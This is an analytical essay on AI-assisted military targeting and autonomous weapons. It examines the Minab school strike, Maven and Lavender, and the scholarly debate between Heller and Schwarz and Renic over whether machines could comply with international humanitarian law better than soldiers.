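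The earlier checks failed at Minab, in southern Iran, where two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what officials told Bloomberg about the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. American databases still listed the site as a military facility, although new walls had apparently separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users had expected the software to flag outdated records.

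This is close to what Renic and Schwarz describe. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone acted out of fear or rage. Each person did part of the work, and what happened to the people inside the building depended on an old label.

The software's share of the blame is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably ordinary human error and not new technology. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares the Minab strike with earlier American strikes, including one on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people. The 2015 strike happened before Project Maven existed, so the military could make such mistakes without it.

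The evidence also conflicts on what people did with the software's output. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to check it again. People trusted a machine too much if Bloomberg's sources are right, but if CNN's are right, they ignored its warnings, which is closer to the opposite failing, which Heller calls "undertrust". Both accounts could be true if they concern different people or different software.

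The case is harder still to interpret because policy and method pushed in the same direction, as they did in Vietnam and the drone programme. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* states that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it. But the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and Torpey reports that this pace left less time for confirmation. The military's civilian-harm teams had also shrunk by about 90%. The team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had gone from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the site before the launch. Leaders chose the pace and the cuts, while the software made the pace possible.

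Heller and Arkin could draw a different lesson from Minab. Satellite images from 2018 showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. A weapon that could recognise these, and was programmed to turn away from schools, might have spared the children after every human check had failed. No weapon has been shown to do this reliably in war, but the possibility is a reason not to treat Minab as evidence against autonomy itself.

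In older strikes, it is also hard to separate the software's role from that of the orders. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes a 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and two other farm labourers were riding home from work in the vehicle, and that the other two died. The military rejected his claim. The software added a target, as Renic and Schwarz would expect, but a person decided that the vehicle was hostile.

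Shabibi also finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. This undercuts the programme's advocates, but a rise in civilian deaths after Maven's introduction does not prove that it caused the rise. Civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria had soared in 2017, when, according to The Intercept (2018), the defense secretary indicated that decisions about airstrikes had moved to lower-level commanders.

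Figures from Gaza suggest that policy can matter more than misidentification. An expert quoted in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) said that Lavender erred in 10% of cases. The Arab Reform Initiative cites Israeli military data, as of May 2025, indicating that five out of six Palestinians killed were civilians. If Israel had killed only the people Lavender marked, a 10% error rate would mean that about one in ten of the dead were civilians. The two figures measure different things, and many strikes may have had nothing to do with Lavender, but its mistakes cannot explain so wide a gap. Much of the rest must come from decisions about whom else a strike was allowed to kill. Lavender still matters on this account, because each name it added gave commanders another such decision to make.

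The war in Ukraine comes closer to a test of autonomy. Heller writes that Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher drones can attack without human intervention, though people normally supervise them and it is unclear whether either side has let them operate fully on their own. He also cites a 2024 *New York Times* report on a Ukrainian quadcopter that locked onto its target and then flew itself. He does not say how many civilians such drones have harmed or spared.

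A better test would compare strikes with and without the software, under the same commanders and rules. Outsiders can rarely attempt this, because armies seldom disclose which strikes involved the software. In February 2024, an official at Central Command said that Maven had helped to identify targets in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, this was the American military's first public statement of that kind about individual strikes.

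## Heller and Renic on comparing soldiers with machines

Without such records, the dispute in the *Harvard National Security Journal* is largely about a comparison that nobody has carried out. Heller argued there in 2023 that machines will one day comply with IHL better than soldiers do. Schwarz and Renic replied in May 2025, and Heller's rejoinder, which also answers the legal scholar Marta Bo, appeared the same month.

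### The standard

In his rejoinder, Heller calls his standard "strictly relational". An army may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if the weapon can comply with IHL at least as well as human soldiers would there, and the state must show that the weapon meets this standard. He thinks machines may meet it in the near future in the air and at sea, but that in dense cities it could take decades or may never happen. In his 2023 article, Heller also argues that if a weapon meets the standard and using it could reduce civilian harm, the state would be legally bound to use it, because IHL requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians.

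In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller describe how researchers could make the comparison. For each rule of IHL, they would list the mental tasks that obeying it requires, measure how well machines and soldiers perform each one, and estimate how far both could improve. To spare a parked truck loaded with building supplies, for example, an attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it is not carrying ammunition. The results would show in which situations machines do better and in which soldiers do.

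Schwarz and Renic write that such a comparison "is not productive". They think it measures people by standards that suit machines, treats war as an engineering problem, and sets a real soldier against an imaginary weapon. They borrow a maxim from the systems theorist Stafford Beer, "the purpose of a system is what it does", and want to judge autonomous weapons by how armies actually use them.

Heller asks whether they reject the comparison in principle or only predict that machines will do worse than soldiers. If they reject it in principle, they would have to oppose a weapon even if it killed fewer civilians, which he finds ethically problematic. He does not object to the prediction, a position he attributes to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, because evidence could change the minds of those who hold it.

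Their reply first defends the deontological objections to machine killing, then argues that the weapons would fail even if only results mattered. The two arguments are consistent, but Heller is right that making both leaves their view of a successful weapon unclear.

But Heller goes too far when he says that his position is falsifiable and Schwarz and Renic's is not. Their prediction that the weapons will make war more brutal is as open to evidence as his prediction that they will make it more humane. He also sets no date for his, so he can answer any failure by saying the technology needs more time. Schwarz and Renic call his confidence "an article of faith", and he says the same of their confidence in people.

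### Human error

In a 2023 article, Heller argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his fear. He cites dozens of psychological studies of real people. In one, researchers made police officers anxious and had them decide whether to shoot suspects who were either holding a gun or surrendering. The officers' error rate almost doubled, to nearly 20%, and the researchers concluded that anxious officers shot about one surrendering suspect in five. In another, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. Many soldiers also shoot badly. When the US Army tested 2,000 of them in simulated combat, a quarter hit fewer than 23 of 40 targets.

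Heller doubts that training can solve this. In a simulated air-defence exercise, experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. The US Army has looked at ways to make soldiers think more analytically, such as considering the opposite of what they are about to decide, but found that these methods take time that soldiers may not have in combat.

Other evidence comes from war rather than the laboratory. Larry Lewis (CNA 2018) blames misidentification for about half of the civilian casualties American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. He describes soldiers who mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Trabucco and Heller explain that Americans had been attacked in the area, the girls had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass, and the soldiers thought the sickles were guns. The soldiers killed one girl and injured four, all aged between six and seventeen.

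The Afghan finding is a good reason to want better recognition, whether by people or machines. But it is a share of casualties, so it doesn't show how often soldiers misidentify people or whether a machine would do so less often. The share is also uncertain, since Heller cites a different estimate, 70%, for Afghanistan and Iraq together. The laboratory studies tested only people, so they can't show whether machines would make fewer mistakes either. Bo objects that human and machine targeting errors are hard to compare when statistics on the human ones are lacking. Heller concedes that no experiment can fully reproduce combat, but thinks the studies come close enough to indicate how likely soldiers are to make mistakes.

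Schwarz and Renic accept that soldiers have these biases. They object that Heller treats people as irredeemable, and he answers that they offer no evidence that soldiers can be redeemed. His argument is stronger on this point, but it shows only that soldiers are easier for machines to outperform than critics suppose.

### Machine error

Heller's evidence about machines is much thinner. To show that machines can recognise uniforms, he cited a system from the Chinese company Malong Technologies that sorts photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy. To show that they can tell real guns from toys, he cited PatScan, a security product from Patriot One that recognises certain types of weapon with "nearly 95%" certainty.

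Schwarz and Renic point out that the first figure came from the company's own material and the second from a promotional video for a product designed for places such as shopping malls and hotels. They argue that even accurate figures of this kind apply only to the limited settings in which the companies tested their products, and photographs from a shop do not show men in camouflage, half hidden by smoke.

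Even if such figures held up in war, most of the people a detector flagged could still be unarmed. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 people in a town carry guns, and that a detector is right about 95% of the armed people and 95% of the unarmed. It would flag nine or ten of the gunmen and about 50 unarmed people, so roughly five out of six people flagged would be unarmed. Overlooking how few people are armed is an example of what psychologists call base rate bias, which Heller's article warns against in soldiers.

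In his rejoinder, Heller doesn't defend the two figures. He agrees that predictions about these weapons nearly always come from companies with a financial interest in them, and that states must not leave the legal review of a weapon to its manufacturer. He now claims, more cautiously, that machines may eventually distinguish lawful targets better than soldiers do in many situations, though not all.

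Schwarz and Renic also argue that developers train and test these systems on limited data, some of it synthetic or inappropriate, and that small departures from that data can confuse the systems. Computer vision has particular trouble recognising what people are doing, and there is too little footage of violence to train it well. They describe error as a feature of probabilistic systems, not a bug, and Heller asks whether that distinction matters "to a dead civilian".

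He also replies that soldiers have the same problem, since no army can train them for everything they may face in combat. He thinks machines would be easier to prepare. They don't need food or sleep, so they can train in more situations, and their training doesn't have to recreate noise, exhaustion or the fear of death.

This answers part of the objection. But practice helps only if it resembles the conditions the weapon will face, and the absence of fear does not make simulated civilians behave like real ones. Weapons running the same software may also all make the same mistake in the same circumstances, whereas a frightened soldier's misjudgement is usually his own. However, engineers who find such a flaw can correct it in all the weapons at once, which no army can do with its soldiers.

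### Trusting the machine

Heller thinks a human supervisor is unlikely to catch the machine's errors because of automation bias, for which he finds a vast amount of evidence. According to the research in his 2023 article, the bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and telling operators to check the machine does not prevent it. It also grows as the machine becomes more accurate, so people are least likely to notice errors when errors are rare.

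The opposite error, undertrust, can be just as deadly. Heller cites Arkin's example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew ignored the ship's combat system when it correctly showed that the Iranian airliner was climbing. Heller concludes that armies should want humans out of the loop if they can trust the weapon, and in the loop otherwise.

That is sensible, but someone must first establish which weapons can be trusted, and where. For this, Heller borrows the idea of "meaningful human certification" from the engineer M. L. Cummings. People select a lawful target or class of targets and make sure, before the fighting, that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers. He argues that these people will judge better than soldiers because they decide in "the cooler moments before combat begins", with time to think and less fear and anger.

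Renic thinks most war crimes happen in war's colder moments, so he has good reason to be suspicious of this. As Heller says, certification could reduce the mistakes of tired and frightened people, but it would not stop an official from calmly approving too broad a category. Heller's studies of stress have little bearing on that danger.

### Visible signs

Schwarz and Renic also object that obeying the law takes human understanding. Heller replies that IHL has a "machine logic". It relies mainly on what soldiers can see, such as a uniform, rather than on what anyone intends. A soldier who wants to surrender is protected only once he shows it, for instance by raising his hands or waving a white flag. Heller thinks this makes the law workable, since people are bad at reading each other's minds.

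Heller admits exceptions. Human Rights Watch imagines a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing to show that it is a game, Heller accepts that a person would be better able than a machine to see that the children are playing. But he argues that a new recruit who had not slept for 36 hours and had recently watched a friend die would very likely make a serious mistake in that situation. Heller also accepts that machines will struggle with proportionality, especially with judging how much military advantage an attack would bring, though he doubts that soldiers do this well.

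Schwarz and Renic call this a narrow conception of the law that separates its letter from its ethos. Heller is right about uniforms and white flags. His account fits wounded fighters less well, because the law also protects fighters incapacitated by their injuries, who may be unable to make any recognised gesture. It is also weaker where fighters don't wear uniforms, which is where the Afghan mistakes occurred. Trabucco and Heller mention one remedy, which is to let the weapon attack only unquestionably lawful targets. That would protect more civilians but make the weapon much less useful in the wars where soldiers misidentify people most.

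### Mercy towards lawful targets

For Schwarz and Renic, it matters that machines have no conception of "the value of life". Heller complains that they never explain why war should be any less violent if a human makes each decision to kill. *Crimes of Dispassion* does offer an answer, agent degradation, but their reply to Heller mentions it only briefly. Wilson (2025) answers more directly in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, arguing that emotions are a source of strength because they prompt empathy and caution, which act as a check on violence.

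Heller objects that compassion cannot prevent mistakes, since a soldier who takes a farmer for a fighter has no reason to pity him as a civilian. He also thinks soldiers are far more likely to carry out an unlawful order to kill civilians than to disobey it. As evidence, he cites a list of 20 places where armed groups or governments were each deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. The list shows that massacres are common, but not how many more there would have been if nobody had refused. Heller suggests that engineers could program a weapon never to attack anyone it identifies as a civilian, but a government planning a massacre would be unlikely to buy such a weapon.

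Heller also argues that sparing *lawful* targets can make war worse. At Anzio in 1944, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring day, unaware that they could shoot him. They scared him away instead. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the German may later have executed prisoners or murdered Jews. He also says that an army whose soldiers often refused to shoot would lose, which would be a disaster if it was defending its country.

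All this is possible, but the German might equally have surrendered a week later without hurting anyone. Aggressors would also have merciless weapons. If mercy can stop a just army from winning, it can also slow down an aggressor, so Heller's argument does not show that removing mercy from both sides would reduce deaths.

In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), the international lawyers Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky defend soldiers' ability to hold back without relying on soldiers being kind. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons follow IHL at least as well as people do. They point out that IHL permits soldiers to kill lawful targets but never requires it. A soldier may hold his fire out of pity, on principle or on a whim. They repeat George Orwell's story of a man he declined to shoot in the Spanish Civil War because the man was running along a trench holding up his trousers,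 and so was "visibly a fellow-creature".

They draw two conclusions from this, the first about dignity. As long as a person can still decide not to fire, the outcome is not fixed in advance for either the attacker or the target. Heller could reply, as he does to other deontological arguments, that many people would give up this openness for a better chance of survival.

The second argument is harder for Heller to dismiss because it concerns results. An army that uses autonomous weapons might apply all the force the law permits against every lawful target, all the time, whereas human armies have used force selectively. War could then become much deadlier without any violations of the law. Heller's standard measures only compliance, so it would not reflect the increase in deaths.

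Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their argument could be outweighed if the weapons dramatically outperformed people and considerably reduced suffering. They add that engineers might build weapons that hold back when the law would let them fire, though they see few signs that states plan to. Arkin's governor already does this in part, since it allows fire only when a rule of engagement calls for force. A commander can also write narrow rules or not deploy the weapon. But no one can write an exception in advance for a man holding up his trousers, because no one thinks of it until he appears.

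### Fewer errors, more strikes

Heller says he wants war to cause as few civilian casualties as possible. He assumes that improving compliance with IHL is the best way to achieve this, and admits that the assumption is "not self-evident". An invented example shows how it could fail. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 strikes and 10% are wrongful, meaning that they hit people or things the law protects from attack. An autonomous weapon halves the error rate to 5%, but also makes it possible to strike more often.

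| Invented case | Strikes | Share that are wrongful | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Weapon, slightly more strikes | 120 | 5% | 6 |
| Weapon, twice as many strikes | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Weapon, four times as many strikes | 400 | 5% | 20 |

In the last case, the weapon has half the soldiers' error rate but causes twice as many wrongs. It would meet Heller's standard in all three cases because he compares rates, but the civilians would be better off only in the first. A weapon with half the error rate does less harm only if it carries out fewer than twice as many strikes.

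Schwarz and Renic come close to this point when they object to the speed and volume of targeting with systems such as Project Maven. Heller discusses speed and scale when he responds to Bo, but he treats them as a problem of automation bias, which matters only if the machine's recommendations are inaccurate. The example does not depend on automation bias, and its machine is more accurate than the people it replaces.

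The arithmetic leaves out factors that could favour Heller. He expects autonomous weapons to hit their targets more precisely, so 20 of their wrongful strikes might kill fewer people than ten bombs dropped by a human crew. The extra strikes might also shorten the war or replace bloodier methods such as shelling. But a commander who can strike four times as often may run out of important targets and turn to doubtful ones, which would push the error rate back up. The table also omits bystanders killed in lawful strikes.

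Heller recognises a similar problem in his 2023 article, where he writes that the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they will make it easier for democracies to go to war. Voters turn against a war when their own soldiers die, and the experiments he cites found that the deaths of foreign civilians have the same effect. A weapon that spared both would remove two of their reasons to object. He does not think this justifies a ban, because the same is true of drones, high-altitude bombing and most other weapons that protect soldiers or civilians. But he recognises that making war more humane could also make it harder to abolish, which he calls the tragedy of autonomous weapons.
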